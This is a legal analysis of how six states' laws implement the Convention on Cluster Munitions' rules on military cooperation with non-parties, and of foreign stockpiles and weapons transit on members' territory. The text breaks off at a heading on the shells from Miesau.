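A similar test applies to military cooperation short of an operation. Where the charge concerns use or transfer, the accused must also show that only the non-party's side used or transferred the weapon, or that she had reasonable cause to believe so. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

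According to the notes, the defence never covers using, developing, producing, acquiring or transferring a cluster munition, or arranging for someone else to acquire one. Possession is not on the list, so a British driver may carry the ally's rockets to the launcher.

Article 21(4) forbids a member to ask expressly for cluster munitions when it alone controls the choice. Section 9 of the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* and the schedule listing the offences that section covers also make no mention of requests, even though the notes quote the Article 21(4) limit in full. A British officer with sole control over the choice could apparently ask for cluster rockets and still raise the defence, as long as the ally's crew fired them. A prosecutor's best argument would be that the officer had used the weapon herself, through the crew. On this point the statute seems more permissive than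 even the exception reading of Article 21.

Australia put some of the protection for soldiers into the offence itself. Under its *Criminal Code Amendment (Cluster Munitions Prohibition) Act 2012*, a helper is guilty only if the other person actually does the prohibited act and the helper intends it. This protects a tanker driver who doesn't intend a cluster munition strike, but it may not protect an officer who has read the strike plan, because Australia's Criminal Code treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

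She would have to rely on a separate defence for military cooperation with non-parties. It protects Australian citizens, members of the defence force and government contractors, but the act must not be connected with the Commonwealth (the Australian state) itself using, making, acquiring, keeping or transferring cluster munitions. The act also must not be an express request to use them when the Commonwealth has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

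The first limit has a gap. Suppose an Australian pilot on exchange with an American squadron drops a cluster bomb on American orders. The defence applies to every offence in the section, including use, and depends on whether the Commonwealth was using the weapon. The pilot could argue that the United States was using it, not the Commonwealth. That argument has some basis, because the general law of state responsibility can treat an officer lent to another state as acting for the borrower. A court might well reject it, since the convention forbids members to use the weapon. In a statement in Australian Defence Magazine's *Ban on cluster munitions in Australia*, the government promised that the convention and the act would apply to Australian personnel during military operations. But the defence is part of the act, so the pilot could still raise it.

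### Canada's exceptions and the dispute over them

The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) has the longest list of exceptions. In joint operations with a non-party, members of the Canadian forces and federal public servants may:

- direct or authorise an activity that may involve the ally's use of cluster munitions
- expressly ask the ally to use them, if the choice of munition is not within the exclusive control of the Canadian forces
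- acquire or possess them, or move them between foreign countries to hand them over, while on exchange or secondment with the ally's forces

Anyone in such an operation may also transport the ally's cluster munitions. A final exception lets them aid, abet or counsel another person to do any of the main prohibited acts if the act "would not be an offence for that other person". An American gunner who fires cluster rockets abroad commits no offence under Canadian law, so a Canadian may help him in almost any way.

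That last exception also makes the limit on requests less clear. Counselling an act means, roughly, recommending or asking for it, so a Canadian who had sole control over the choice of munition could claim to be counselling the ally's crew. A court would probably hold that the specific limit prevails over the general exception, but the drafters could have made this clear.

Canada's 1998 orders on landmines were much stricter than its 2014 act on cluster munitions. The orders barred any force under Canadian command from using landmines, but the act allows a Canadian general to authorise an operation in which American troops under her command use cluster munitions.

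Parliament argued about these exceptions for two years. The government's original bill let exchange officers use cluster munitions as well as acquire and possess them. An exchange officer fills a post in another country's unit, flies its aircraft and takes orders from its commanders, so refusing a mission may mean giving up the post. In December 2013 a Commons committee deleted the word "using" from the bill. A Canadian pilot with an American squadron may therefore carry cluster bombs but commits a crime by dropping them, which is an awkward rule to follow in flight.

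Opponents of the bill wanted much more than that. Green Party leader Elizabeth May's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act (Bill S-10)* reproduces a debate on 11 June 2013 in which she criticized the exception for aiding and abetting as a "carve-out" that would let Canada help the United States invest in, use and transfer cluster munitions. She asked whether the government should drop the exception. Lois Brown, replying for the government, granted that everyone would want this "in a perfect world", but said that the United States was Canada's closest ally and that the government did not want its soldiers to face criminal charges.

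A year later Randall Garrison, of the opposition New Democrats, asked to remove the whole section on joint operations, so that Canada could tell even its closest allies that the weapons were unacceptable. According to openparliament.ca's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), Brown replied that other countries had written such clauses into their laws, and read out New Zealand's. This was a poor example, because New Zealand's clause protects a soldier "merely" for taking part in operations with a non-party, and copying it would have resolved most of the opposition's complaint.

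The government also had to explain how the bill fitted the duty in Article 21(2) to discourage allies from using the weapon. openparliament.ca's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2013) records the government's answer that urging the Americans to destroy their stockpiles was its own job, at the United Nations and elsewhere, and not that of military personnel. The duty falls on the state, which can choose who speaks for it, but allies often decide which weapons to use in a headquarters where the only Canadians present are soldiers. One member who had served in the armed forces said more frankly that Canada could not use cluster munitions but "would take advantage of it if it is there".

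A military lawyer made the best case for the Canadian clause, in evidence published on openparliament.ca. An air controller may call for a strike by an aircraft that the ally armed hours earlier. A soldier may ask for artillery and learn that it is firing submunitions only when the first round lands. If the soldier then sends corrected coordinates, a prosecutor could call that an express request for cluster munitions. The lawyer said negotiators had added the words about exclusive control to Article 21(4) with such cases in mind.

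Prosecuting that soldier would be harsh, but the example supports a much narrower exception than the one Canada adopted. An exception limited to troops in contact with the enemy, or to requests that leave the choice of munition to the ally, would have protected him without also covering a staff officer who recommends cluster munitions in a planning meeting a week before the attack.

### Ireland, New Zealand and Norway

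Ireland's *Cluster Munitions And Anti-Personnel Mines Act 2008* exempts some soldiers from the offence of helping with prohibited acts, but not from its other offences. The exemption covers soldiers planning or carrying out operations in a United Nations force to which Ireland and a state outside the treaty both contribute. It also covers soldiers working with such a state while posted outside Ireland, including on secondment to an international organisation. An Irish officer in either situation may therefore help to plan a cluster munition strike, but an Irish driver with the rockets in her lorry would still commit the offence of possessing them.

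Within those settings the exemption covers "any act done or omission made", whatever the person knew, except an express request when the choice of munition is within the person's exclusive control. This is wider than the Irish government's own view of the convention, under which deliberate help is a breach. Irish Statute Book (2026) lists no amendment to the clause, and in its *Intervention on National Implementation Measures* (2018) Ireland said that the convention provides for its exceptions.

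The Irish offence may also be narrower than its drafters intended. Revised Acts' *Cluster Munitions And Anti-Personnel Mines Act 2008* (2008) makes it a crime to assist someone "to commit an offence" of using or possessing the weapon. But those offences cover acts abroad only if a member of the Irish forces commits them or they happen on an Irish ship or aircraft. An American gunner in a foreign country commits no Irish offence, so an Irish officer who helps him arguably commits none either, even without the exemption. Article 16 on state responsibility has the same gap. An Irish court might reject this reading because it would give the exemption very little effect.

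By contrast, New Zealand's *Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act 2009* punishes anyone who "in any way" assists, encourages or induces a prohibited act. Negotiators had dropped the words "in any way" from the convention. Under the Act's clause on joint operations, a member of the armed forces does not commit an offence "merely by engaging" in military activities with a non-party state that has the capability to do what the Act prohibits. The clause does not protect a soldier who gives specific help with a cluster munition strike.

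A separate offence covers members of the armed forces who expressly request cluster munitions when New Zealand's forces have exclusive control over the choice. A defence lawyer could argue that Parliament would not have needed this offence if every request already counted as encouragement, so other requests must be lawful. The same argument is serious when applied to Article 21(4), but it is weaker here because the separate offence has its own use. A request could breach it even if the ally ignored the request, whereas the general offence is about encouraging another person "to engage in" the conduct.

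Norway's statute contains no exception. Stortinget's *Odelstingsbeslutning nr. 4* (2008), the text as passed by parliament's larger chamber, forbids using, developing, producing, acquiring, storing or transferring cluster munitions "in violation of" the convention. It punishes complicity in the same way, and negligence with up to six months in prison. Because the ban refers to the convention, what it prohibits depends partly on the disputed meaning of Article 21.

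The guidance on joint operations is in the preparatory documents, which Norwegian courts take seriously when they interpret a statute. The foreign affairs committee explained in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utenrikskomiteen om lov om gjennomføring av Konvensjonen om klaseammunisjon* (2008) that Norway could join exercises and operations in which non-parties use cluster munitions. As a result, acts with only a remote and indirect connection to that use would not be criminal. Norwegian forces could not breach the convention themselves or ask others to do what it forbids. Human Rights Watch (2010) cites a similar statement in an annex to the bill that the exemption for joint operations does not permit members to do what the convention bans.

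The Norwegian approach bases soldiers' protection on how much they contribute, which is close to what governments said they wanted in 2008. Its drawback is uncertainty, because a sergeant has to judge for herself whether refuelling a particular convoy is remote enough to be protected, and the statute doesn't mention remoteness.

### The officer under six laws

Suppose the officer serves in the coalition headquarters abroad and knows that the ally will fire cluster rockets at the enemy gun battery. The table applies each law to her clearing the airspace and to four other acts by her or her compatriots. "Probably" marks answers that depend on how the statute is interpreted. No court seems to have tested any of these answers.

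| Is it a crime to ... | Britain | Canada | Australia | Ireland | New Zealand | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear the airspace for the strike? | No | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| drive the ally's rockets to the launcher? | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| ask for cluster rockets by name, if the ally can refuse? | No | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| ask for them, if her own side alone controls the choice? | Unclear | Probably | Yes, if the ally fires | Probably | Yes | Yes |
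| fire them while on exchange with the ally's unit? | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer for the Norwegian who clears the airspace depends on whether the ally needs her clearance before it can launch. If it does, her contribution is hardly remote. The New Zealander has less room to argue that the help was too remote, because the phrase "in any way" allows little distinction between degrees of help.

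Ireland's law is the least consistent. A staff officer may recommend the weapon, but the driver who delivers it would be guilty of an offence, although the recommendation may have mattered more. The drafters exempted the offence of helping but not that of possession. The British and Canadian laws avoid this inconsistency by exempting transport too, but they therefore allow more conduct.

Two officers from different member states could do the same work for the same strike and face different legal consequences at home. An American commander who wants the rockets fired would therefore have good reason to give the task to a British officer.

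### Whether soldiers need this much protection

Governments justify these clauses mainly by pointing to soldiers who help unintentionally or whose work is only distantly connected with a cluster strike. The worry is reasonable because a legislature may punish mere carelessness, as Norway's does with its offence of negligence.

Most of the laws would protect people who helped unwittingly even without their clauses on joint operations. Australia requires intention, and Britain has a separate defence for people with no reason to suspect that prohibited weapons were involved. The broad clauses also protect people who suspected or knew, and those two groups deserve different treatment. A British driver who has heard a rumour can't realistically refuse to refuel every convoy, and without section 9 she could face a charge. An officer who has seen the strike plan knows which mission involves cluster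 rockets and can ask a colleague to take it. A clause limited to people who did not know, or whose help was remote, would cover the driver but not the officer.

Human Rights Watch warned that under the broad reading of Article 21, soldiers "could load the gun so long as they did not pull the trigger". The Canadian act comes close to allowing this. It lets Canadians carry the munitions and plan and request attacks with them, but the deletion of "using" keeps them from firing the munitions themselves.

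Supporters would reply that soldiers need to know in advance what is a crime, and that a short list of forbidden acts is easier to teach than a test of remoteness. British politicians still make this argument. According to Hansard, in June 2025 a peer asked for an assurance that troops would not find themselves "walking into a legal minefield", and the minister replied that the convention neither constrained British military capability nor prevented cooperation with allies. Clarity is a real advantage of the British and Canadian laws, but it is an argument for precise drafting, and a precise clause can be narrow. Instead of section 9, Parliament could just as easily have written "a person may refuel an ally's vehicles".

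Prosecutors' discretion offers some further protection. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and in New Zealand, a prosecution needs an attorney general's consent. In Canada, the attorney general must personally consent in writing unless the case goes to a court martial. These officials could refuse consent if a confused soldier committed a technical breach. Few soldiers would want to depend on this discretion, and it also gives a government some power to shield people who acted on its orders.

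### Orders, caveats and rules of engagement

A criminal defence helps soldiers after they have assisted. Armed forces also have ways to keep their personnel out of cluster munition strikes, and member states used these methods for landmines for a decade before Article 21 was drafted.

The simplest method is a national order. It can forbid acts that the statute allows, and disobeying it is an offence under military law. Ireland used an order to back up its loose statute. Orders are quick to change and can go into far more detail than an act of parliament, but outsiders often can't read them. Britain's forces have one on cluster munitions, the Chief of the Defence Staff's Operational Directive 09/14. UnHerd (2023) published extracts, which repeat the rules that British nationals may not use cluster munitions anywhere and that Article 21 allows continued operations with states outside the convention.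 The information stayed public only after Britain's Information Commissioner's Office intervened.

A soldier must follow her own country's orders, but a coalition commander from another country may not know about them. Her government can inform the coalition through a national caveat, a restriction it attaches to the forces it lends. For example, it could state that none of its staff will plan, clear or supply a cluster munition strike. The headquarters would then have to assign someone from a state outside the treaty to fill in for her on such missions. The Dutch government has promised its parliament caveats of this kind.

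A government can act even earlier, when the coalition writes its rules of engagement. Canada and other states refused to accept rules that let a combined force use landmines, and they could do the same for cluster munitions. This would keep cluster munitions out of the combined force's operations, but an ally could still fire them under national command. If such a strike needs a treaty member's help, the member can refuse, using the "red card" that coalition partners used in Iraq in 2003.

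These tools have drawbacks. A caveat requires spare staff from other countries and may delay an urgent strike. It works well for a planned attack on a fixed gun battery, but badly when troops under fire need whatever aircraft are overhead. Allies may resent it, particularly if their own soldiers are waiting for support. These tools also do not bind a court, so a New Zealand officer whose orders wrongly permitted her to clear the airspace could still have committed the offence.

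Even so, orders and caveats remove much of the practical need for a broad defence. A soldier whose government has already told the ally what she will not do is less likely to have to choose between disobeying a commander and breaking the law. Orders and caveats also give the ally a reason to choose another munition, which a defence does not, because if every other member of the coalition refuses to handle cluster strikes, the state outside the treaty has to staff the whole operation itself.

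### No known prosecutions

There appears to be no public record of anyone in the six countries being prosecuted for helping an ally with cluster munitions. This is weak evidence of how soldiers have behaved, because British, Canadian and Australian law permits most of the conduct that might otherwise be prosecuted, and a case in the other three countries would need evidence from inside a coalition headquarters. Soldiers may also have had few opportunities to give such help.

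Under Britain's law, the state itself can't commit the crime, but someone with a sufficient interest may ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to declare an act of the Crown unlawful because it contravenes the statute. It is uncertain whether section 9 would protect the government in such a case, because it gives a defence to "a person charged with an offence" but does not expressly make the act itself lawful. A claimant could argue that the Crown has contravened the statute even if the officer has a defence. The government would answer that Parliament can hardly have meant to permit the officer's work and condemn the state for ordering it.

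## Foreign weapons stored on a member's territory

The criminal laws on joint operations mostly concern what a member's soldiers do abroad, but a member can also help an ally by letting it keep weapons at a base on the member's territory. Suppose the cluster rockets in the coalition officer's case had come from a depot that the ally runs in her country. Her government doesn't own the rockets and has no key to the depot. Whether it must get rid of them depends on the treaty. The cluster munitions treaty requires members to destroy cluster munitions under their "jurisdiction and control", so the answer there depends partly on whether "and" means that both are required.

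### What each treaty requires of the host

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a new member to report foreign chemical weapons on its territory within 30 days, under the reporting rules in *Article III* from the OPCW, which oversees the convention. This duty covers weapons that another state owns and possesses, and that are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. The U.S. government's analysis of the convention gives a foreign military base as an example of such a place. If the host can't describe the weapons in detail for legal or political reasons, it may leave details out as long as it explains why. If the owner is also a member, it must supply the full inventory itself.

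The host must also make the "fullest efforts" to have the weapons removed within a year of the convention taking effect for that state, according to the OPCW's *Article IV*. If the weapons remain after that, the host may ask the organisation and the other members to help destroy them. Because the duty is to try, a host that pressed an unwilling ally for a year and failed would not necessarily be in breach.

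The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* is stricter. A member may never allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons "in its territory or at any place under its jurisdiction or control". A state that joins with another country's weapons already on its soil must declare them within 30 days and ensure their prompt removal, by a deadline that the members' first meeting was to set. Because the treaty covers the whole territory, a host can't avoid the ban by saying that a base belongs, in practice, to another state. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which are widely reported to host American nuclear bombs, would have to have them removed if they joined.

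The landmine and cluster munitions treaties require members to destroy stockpiles but don't mention weapons belonging to another state, which leaves open whether the duty extends to an ally's stockpiles. Article 4 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention covers mines that a member "owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The Convention on Cluster Munitions, agreed at a diplomatic conference in Dublin, covers munitions under a member's "jurisdiction and control".

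| Treaty | Foreign weapons covered | What the host must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Those on its territory that another state owns or possesses, or that are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control | Report them and make the "fullest efforts" to have them removed | 30 days to report, one year for removal |
| Ottawa Convention | Those under the host's jurisdiction *or* control | Destroy them or ensure their destruction | Four years |
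| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Those under the host's jurisdiction *and* control | Destroy them or ensure their destruction | Eight years, with possible extensions |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Those in its territory or any place under its jurisdiction or control | Never allow them; declare and remove any already there | 30 days to declare, then a deadline set by the members |

### "Jurisdiction or control" and "jurisdiction and control"

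Jurisdiction is the legal authority to make and enforce rules, which a state normally has throughout its territory. Control is the practical power to decide what happens to something. On most foreign bases the two are at least partly separate, because the host remains sovereign over the land while the visiting force guards the depot and decides who enters.

If the depot in the officer's country held landmines, jurisdiction alone would oblige her government to destroy them or see that the ally did, even though it had no access to the depot. If the depot held cluster rockets, the duty would apply only if her government had both jurisdiction and control. The ally controls the rockets, so this duty would let her government leave them where they are. The ally wouldn't have to destroy them either, because it never joined the treaty.

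The draft that went to the Dublin conference had "jurisdiction or control", and Human Rights Watch says the change to "and" seems to have been a clerical error that nobody reversed. The final text gives this some support, because Articles 4 and 5, on clearing unexploded munitions and helping victims, both use "jurisdiction or control". It is hard to see why a government would owe less to people living near a live stockpile than to people living near unexploded munitions.

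But the difference in wording between the articles also counts against Human Rights Watch's reading, because interpreters usually assume that drafters who use different words mean different things. The United States had lobbied governments during the negotiations about its stockpiles on their territory, so it is at least plausible that the drafters changed the wording deliberately. The surrounding text also fits a member's own stocks better. Article 3 requires each member to separate these munitions from those it keeps "for operational use" and to mark them for destruction, which a host could hardly do inside an American depot.

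Under the Vienna Convention's rules, the earlier draft can't override the word "and", because its meaning is clear. The parties could correct the text if they agreed that it contained an error, but they haven't. The destruction duty in the cluster munitions treaty therefore probably doesn't cover a depot that the visiting force actually runs alone. It would cover a depot if the host's forces hold its keys, or if the ally needs the host's permission to move anything.

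Governments that want to keep a foreign stockpile usually rely on the agreement under which the visiting force uses the base. They argue that it gives the visitor authority over its own property, so the host has no right to inspect a bunker or power to empty it. Responsible Statecraft's *US sending cluster munitions to Ukraine via Germany* reports that, under the agreement covering American troops in Germany, cluster munitions on American bases do not count as under German jurisdiction and control, although little about the agreement is public.

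This argument is good on control but much weaker on jurisdiction, because a base agreement normally limits how the host enforces its law on the base without handing over the land. Under the American analysis of the chemical weapons treaty, the duty to destroy weapons in "any place under its jurisdiction or control" covers a member's territory, whoever owns the weapons. The same analysis also describes a foreign base as a place under the visitor's jurisdiction or control. These readings are compatible because two states can each have some authority over the same depot. The landmine treaty requires only jurisdiction or control, so the host's share of authority is enough for the treaty to apply.

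A host also consented to its base agreement with the United States, and that agreement can't reduce the host's obligations to the other members of a treaty. The host may not be able to enter the bunker, but it can ask the ally to remove the weapons and can refuse to renew the agreement on the same terms.

### Whether hosting is assistance

The assistance ban might apply even if the destruction duty doesn't. Stockpiling is a prohibited activity, and the ban covers help to "anyone", so it doesn't matter who owns the weapons or controls the building. A government that provides the land, and perhaps guards the site, makes it possible for the ally to keep its stockpile there. The Cluster Munition Coalition lists "securing, storing, or transporting" a non-member's cluster munitions among the forms of help the treaty bans.

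A host with a duty to destroy the weapons has years to act, but the assistance ban applies from the day the host joins. That seems too harsh for a state that was already storing an ally's weapons when it joined. The chemical weapons treaty more sensibly requires the host to get the weapons removed within a year. That treaty also bans assistance, so its drafters evidently did not think that a foreign stockpile put the host in breach the moment it joined. A fair reading of the other treaties would take into account whether the host is trying to end the arrangement. A host that signs a new lease or agrees to a fresh delivery is in a much worse position than one that is negotiating a removal.

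The ban on transfers adds little to the limits on foreign stockpiles. Under the cluster munitions treaty, a transfer requires a change of title and control as well as physical movement, so an ally that ships its own cluster munitions to its own depot on a member's territory has not transferred them.

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty prohibits assistance "in any way" and separately prohibits stationing. Supporters of hosting can argue that the second ban would be unnecessary if assistance already included hosting. This argument has some force, but the separate ban would still be useful in that case. It covers a host that merely tolerates the weapons, without requiring proof that tolerance is assistance, and it is tied to a procedure for declaring and removing them. The overlap is also weak evidence of what different governments meant by "assist" in the 1997 landmine treaty or the 2008 cluster munitions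 treaty.

Article 21 makes the question harder for cluster munitions, because hosting a base can easily be described as military cooperation. If it is, a member may help an ally keep a stockpile there under the exception reading, but not under the no-exception reading.

If assistance requires knowledge, a host also has a reason not to ask what foreign forces store on its territory. A US Army spokesperson had confirmed that American cluster munition shells were in the depot at Miesau, but when reporters asked about them, German ministers and officials answered that they could not confirm the presence of such weapons on the bases. The chemical weapons treaty makes it harder for a host to remain uninformed, because the host has to report a foreign stockpile and explain any gaps. The cluster munitions treaty has no separate reporting duty for weapons that belong to another state.

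### American landmines in member states

The landmine treaty has stricter wording than the cluster munitions treaty on both points. It uses the phrase "jurisdiction or control" and has no equivalent of Article 21. It was also the first of the two under which a large foreign stockpile became an issue. Landmine Monitor (2002) counted about 371,000 American anti-personnel mines in five member states, and more in Greece, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

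| Host | American mines | What the host did |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 | Required their removal by 1 March 2003 |
| Japan | 115,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |
| Germany | 112,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |
| Qatar | 11,000 | Still hosted mines in February 2003 |
| Britain (Diego Garcia) | 10,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |
| Greece (signatory) | 1,100 | Not yet bound by the destruction deadline |

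These figures are campaigners' estimates. By 2000 Human Rights Watch had identified 7,776 artillery-fired mines in Qatar and thought Germany and Japan probably held the same type. It warned, however, that the American military routinely changed the quantities and locations. By 2002 the United States had also removed its mines from Italy and Spain, both treaty members.

Norway had the largest stockpile and the clearest policy. Human Rights Watch's *Antipersonnel Mine Stockpile Destruction* (2003) reports that Norway's agreement with the United States required the American mines to be removed by 1 March 2003, Norway's deadline for destroying its own stockpile. Norway thus applied the deadline to the American mines too, whether or not it thought the treaty obliged it to. The treaty calls for destruction, but Norway settled for removal, which leaves the owner free to keep the mines elsewhere.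 Removal probably met Norway's obligations, since mines that leave the country before the deadline are no longer under the host's jurisdiction. It was also realistic, because Norway could not force the United States to destroy its mines.

Germany, Japan and Britain said that the American mines were not under their jurisdiction or control, so the destruction duty didn't apply. Britain repeated this in writing after campaigners handed out a fact sheet on the subject at a treaty meeting in May 2001. For this argument to hold, the governments had to show that they had neither jurisdiction nor control. The United States may well have controlled the mines, but the claim about jurisdiction is harder to defend, particularly for Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island that Britain administered as its own territory and let the United States use as a base. A government can't show that it lacks jurisdiction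 over part of its own territory just by pointing out that another state runs the storage site there.

The "or" in the landmine treaty's phrase "jurisdiction or control" therefore mattered less in practice than it should have. Three host states avoided the duty to destroy the mines by denying that they had either jurisdiction or control. Their denials did not settle whether the ban on assistance applied, since a state can help an ally keep mines in a place it does not control.

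The same issue may have arisen in Tajikistan, where Human Rights Watch thought Russia was probably storing mines in 2003. Tajikistan's answer about mine-laying was that the two armies had separate chains of command, which is relevant to control but not to jurisdiction.

### American cluster munitions

Britain was more cooperative on cluster munitions, though the treaty's wording gave it a better legal excuse not to be. In 2008 it announced that it did not consider itself legally obliged to have American stocks removed, but that it would seek their removal within the eight years allowed for destroying stockpiles, in keeping with the spirit of the convention. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Britain and Norway during 2010, and the Cluster Munition Coalition reports that both countries have confirmed this.

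It isn't known how many weapons were involved, but the removals are the best evidence that a host can influence an ally's stockpile. The American stocks were gone within about two years of Britain's announcement, and both countries still host or train with American forces. This doesn't show that pressure would work everywhere. The United States may have had little military use for these stocks, and it gave up far less by emptying depots in Britain than it would in Japan.

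Elsewhere the evidence comes mainly from leaked American diplomatic cables. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, they show that the United States kept cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Italy, Japan and Spain, which are now members, and in Israel, Qatar and possibly Kuwait, which are not. Responsible Statecraft adds Germany. WikiLeaks published the cables in 2010 and 2011, so at best they show where the weapons were about 15 years ago. Afghanistan certainly no longer hosts an American base, since US forces left in 2021. Nobody outside the governments concerned seems to know whether the weapons are still in the other countries.

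The gap also affects stockpile destruction, the convention's best-known success. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (September 2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, reported that 42 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, 1.49 million cluster munitions in total. Germany had destroyed 573,700 of these by 2015, more than any other member. These figures count only declared stocks. A host that thinks an ally's munitions fall outside Article 3 has no reason to declare them, so a member can finish destroying its own stockpile and still have an American one on its territory.

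### Visiting forces in British and Australian law

Britain and Australia both allowed for foreign stockpiles when they wrote their cluster munitions laws. Section 8 of the British act of 2010 lets the Secretary of State authorise visiting forces from states outside the convention to possess cluster munitions in Britain or move them through it. Without that authorisation, the section would not protect an American airman with a cluster bomb at a British base.

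Australia's 2012 act exempts military personnel of non-party states from its offences when they stockpile, keep or transfer cluster munitions in connection with their use of bases, ships or aircraft in Australia. The government has said its policy is not to approve foreign stockpiles in the country. That policy matters more than the exemption while it lasts, but a later government could drop it without parliament's approval.

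The British method is better in one respect: a minister has to decide to let the weapons in, so the government cannot plausibly say later that it did not know about them. But that decision also strengthens the case that the government is assisting a prohibited activity, because signing an authorisation is an act, whereas a host that relies on an old base agreement can claim to be doing nothing.

Both laws protect the foreign soldier, but he was never the main concern, because the convention doesn't bind the country that sent him. Neither law settles whether the host government breaks the convention by letting the weapons in.

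### Which members think hosting is prohibited

In 2025 the Cluster Munition Coalition counted at least 34 members and signatories that consider both foreign stockpiling and transit prohibited. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden have supported the opposite view. The count combines storage and transit, so it does not identify any states that would prohibit an ally's stockpile but allow its weapons to pass through.

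Ten of the 34 states belong to NATO, including France, Norway and Spain. Many of the others have never had an American depot on their territory. Bulgaria, Madagascar, Malta and Mexico told Human Rights Watch or other bodies that hosting foreign stockpiles was prohibited, but none of them had one. Norway's view deserves more weight because it had both foreign mines and foreign cluster munitions on its territory and had them removed.

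States divide differently on this question than on Article 21. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan are consistent, since they read Article 21 as an exception and also accept hosting. But Portugal and Sweden accept hosting and transit even though they are among the 38 states that reject the exception. They may think that Article 21 leaves the assistance ban intact, but that the ban doesn't cover letting an ally store or move weapons on their territory. That position is coherent, but it requires a narrow idea of assistance. Under it, a Swedish officer who guarded an ally's rockets in a joint operation could be assisting with a prohibited stockpile, while her government, which had lent the ally the land for the stockpile, would not be.

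Of the 34 states that say hosting foreign weapons is prohibited, only 25 are also among the 38 that have rejected the exception reading. France and Spain are among the nine that have not.

About 80 members and signatories, including Germany, are on neither side of the storage and transit count. The coalition took Germany off the list of 34 (then 35) in 2024 after the reports about Miesau. Germany had never made a formal statement on the subject, and the coalition had inferred its view from German legislation. Of the four members that the coalition links to American stocks on the basis of the cables, Japan accepts hosting, while Italy and Afghanistan are on neither list. The fourth, Spain, says that hosting is prohibited, but it is hosting munitions itself if the cables were right and the stocks are still there.

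## Transit of prohibited weapons through a member's territory

An ally that keeps prohibited weapons in a member state has to bring them in and move them again before using them. The route may cross other members that have no American base and never agreed to store weapons. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties ban "transfer", but neither contains a rule on transit, the passage of weapons through a country without a change of owner. Germany faced this gap when American cluster munitions left a depot on its soil for Ukraine, and Bulgaria may face it next.

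### What counts as a transfer

The landmine and cluster munition treaties define transfer in almost identical words. It involves, "in addition to the physical movement" of the weapons into or out of national territory, "the transfer of title to and control over" them. The wording comes from a 1996 protocol that restricts landmines without banning them. On the natural reading, the weapons must cross a border and their ownership and control must pass to someone else. The United States would meet only the first condition if it moved its own shells across a border from one of its depots to another.

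The phrase "in addition to" does not naturally introduce two separate kinds of transfer, though a government could argue that it does and that movement alone is therefore enough. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers movement alone much more plainly, because it lists transit among the activities defined as "transfer".

The cluster munitions treaty lets a member transfer the weapons to another member for destruction, for clearance training or for developing countermeasures. Handicap International knows of no member that has transferred them for any other purpose since the treaty took effect in 2010. The landmine treaty permits transfers for destruction and does not require the recipient to be a member. A third country may let these lawful shipments cross its territory, because it is assisting an activity the treaty allows.

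These permissions do not cover an ally that takes its own munitions home. The United States, which is not a member, kept ownership of the cluster munitions it removed from Norway and Britain in 2010. If any of them had been stored in a landlocked country, they would have had to cross a neighbour's territory. On a strict view of transit, the neighbour would have been helping the United States keep stockpiling, and foreign stockpiles would become harder to remove. A sensible rule on transit therefore has to consider where the weapons are going.

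### Whether letting weapons through is assistance

Governments that accept transit can argue from the definition of "transfer". The drafters limited it to movements with a change of ownership, so they presumably did not mean to ban other movements. The limit would achieve very little if the assistance ban covered those movements anyway. The negotiators in Dublin also could have added the word "transit" in 2008 but did not.

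Critics of transit can reply that the narrow definition applies to what a member itself does with the weapons, while the assistance ban applies to helping others do what the treaty forbids its members to do. Moving shells is not forbidden in itself, but storing them, delivering them to a new owner and firing them are, and each may depend on the journey. The definition would still matter, for instance, when a member takes its own training munitions to an exercise abroad.

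The critics have the better argument when the weapons are being taken to a war. A country that knowingly lets cluster shells cross its territory to reach a gun battery contributes to their use, regardless of who owns them when they cross the border. Their argument is weaker when shells are moved between two depots in peacetime, because allowing transit then contributes only to stockpiling, which might have continued without it.

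The history of the text gives the critics some support. Human Rights Watch reported that by 2009 nearly all landmine treaty members with a stated view considered the transit of mines prohibited. Delegates in Dublin who shared that view had little reason to change the wording they were copying. But many members had never stated a view, and delegates who thought transit lawful had no reason to change the wording either.

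The United States did not think the definition had settled the matter. In a confidential cable sent shortly before the signing ceremony, *Demarche to NATO and Coalition Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), the US State Department warned that the convention could limit American forces' ability to store cluster munitions and move them in transit. The department thought this depended on how members interpreted Article 21. As with hosting, members that read the article as an exception can treat transit as military cooperation.

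### Land, air and sea

A country does not assist an activity merely by failing to stop something it has no right to stop. Under the law of the sea, foreign ships, including warships, have a right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial waters, and a stronger right of passage through straits used for international navigation. A treaty member has therefore not normally assisted anyone when an American warship carrying cluster bombs passes through its territorial waters.

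Aircraft have no such general right over land. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, military aircraft need a state's permission to fly over its territory, and civil aircraft need permission to carry munitions of war. The phrase "mere overflight" is misleading, since someone in the government has usually agreed to the flight. The government may not know what the cargo is, particularly if it issues permits for whole classes of flights. Lorries and trains also need consent, and they use the host's roads and rails.

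A ship that stops in harbour is harder to classify. Members of the German parliament have cited a leaked 2009 American cable about Diego Garcia. According to their summary, Britain's demand that the United States remove its cluster munitions did not cover those aboard American ships there, although each stay required an exemption. If the summary is right, Britain treated munitions on ships more leniently than munitions stored on land. That makes sense for a ship that stops to refuel, but much less for one that stays at anchor as a floating depot.

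### The shells from Miesau

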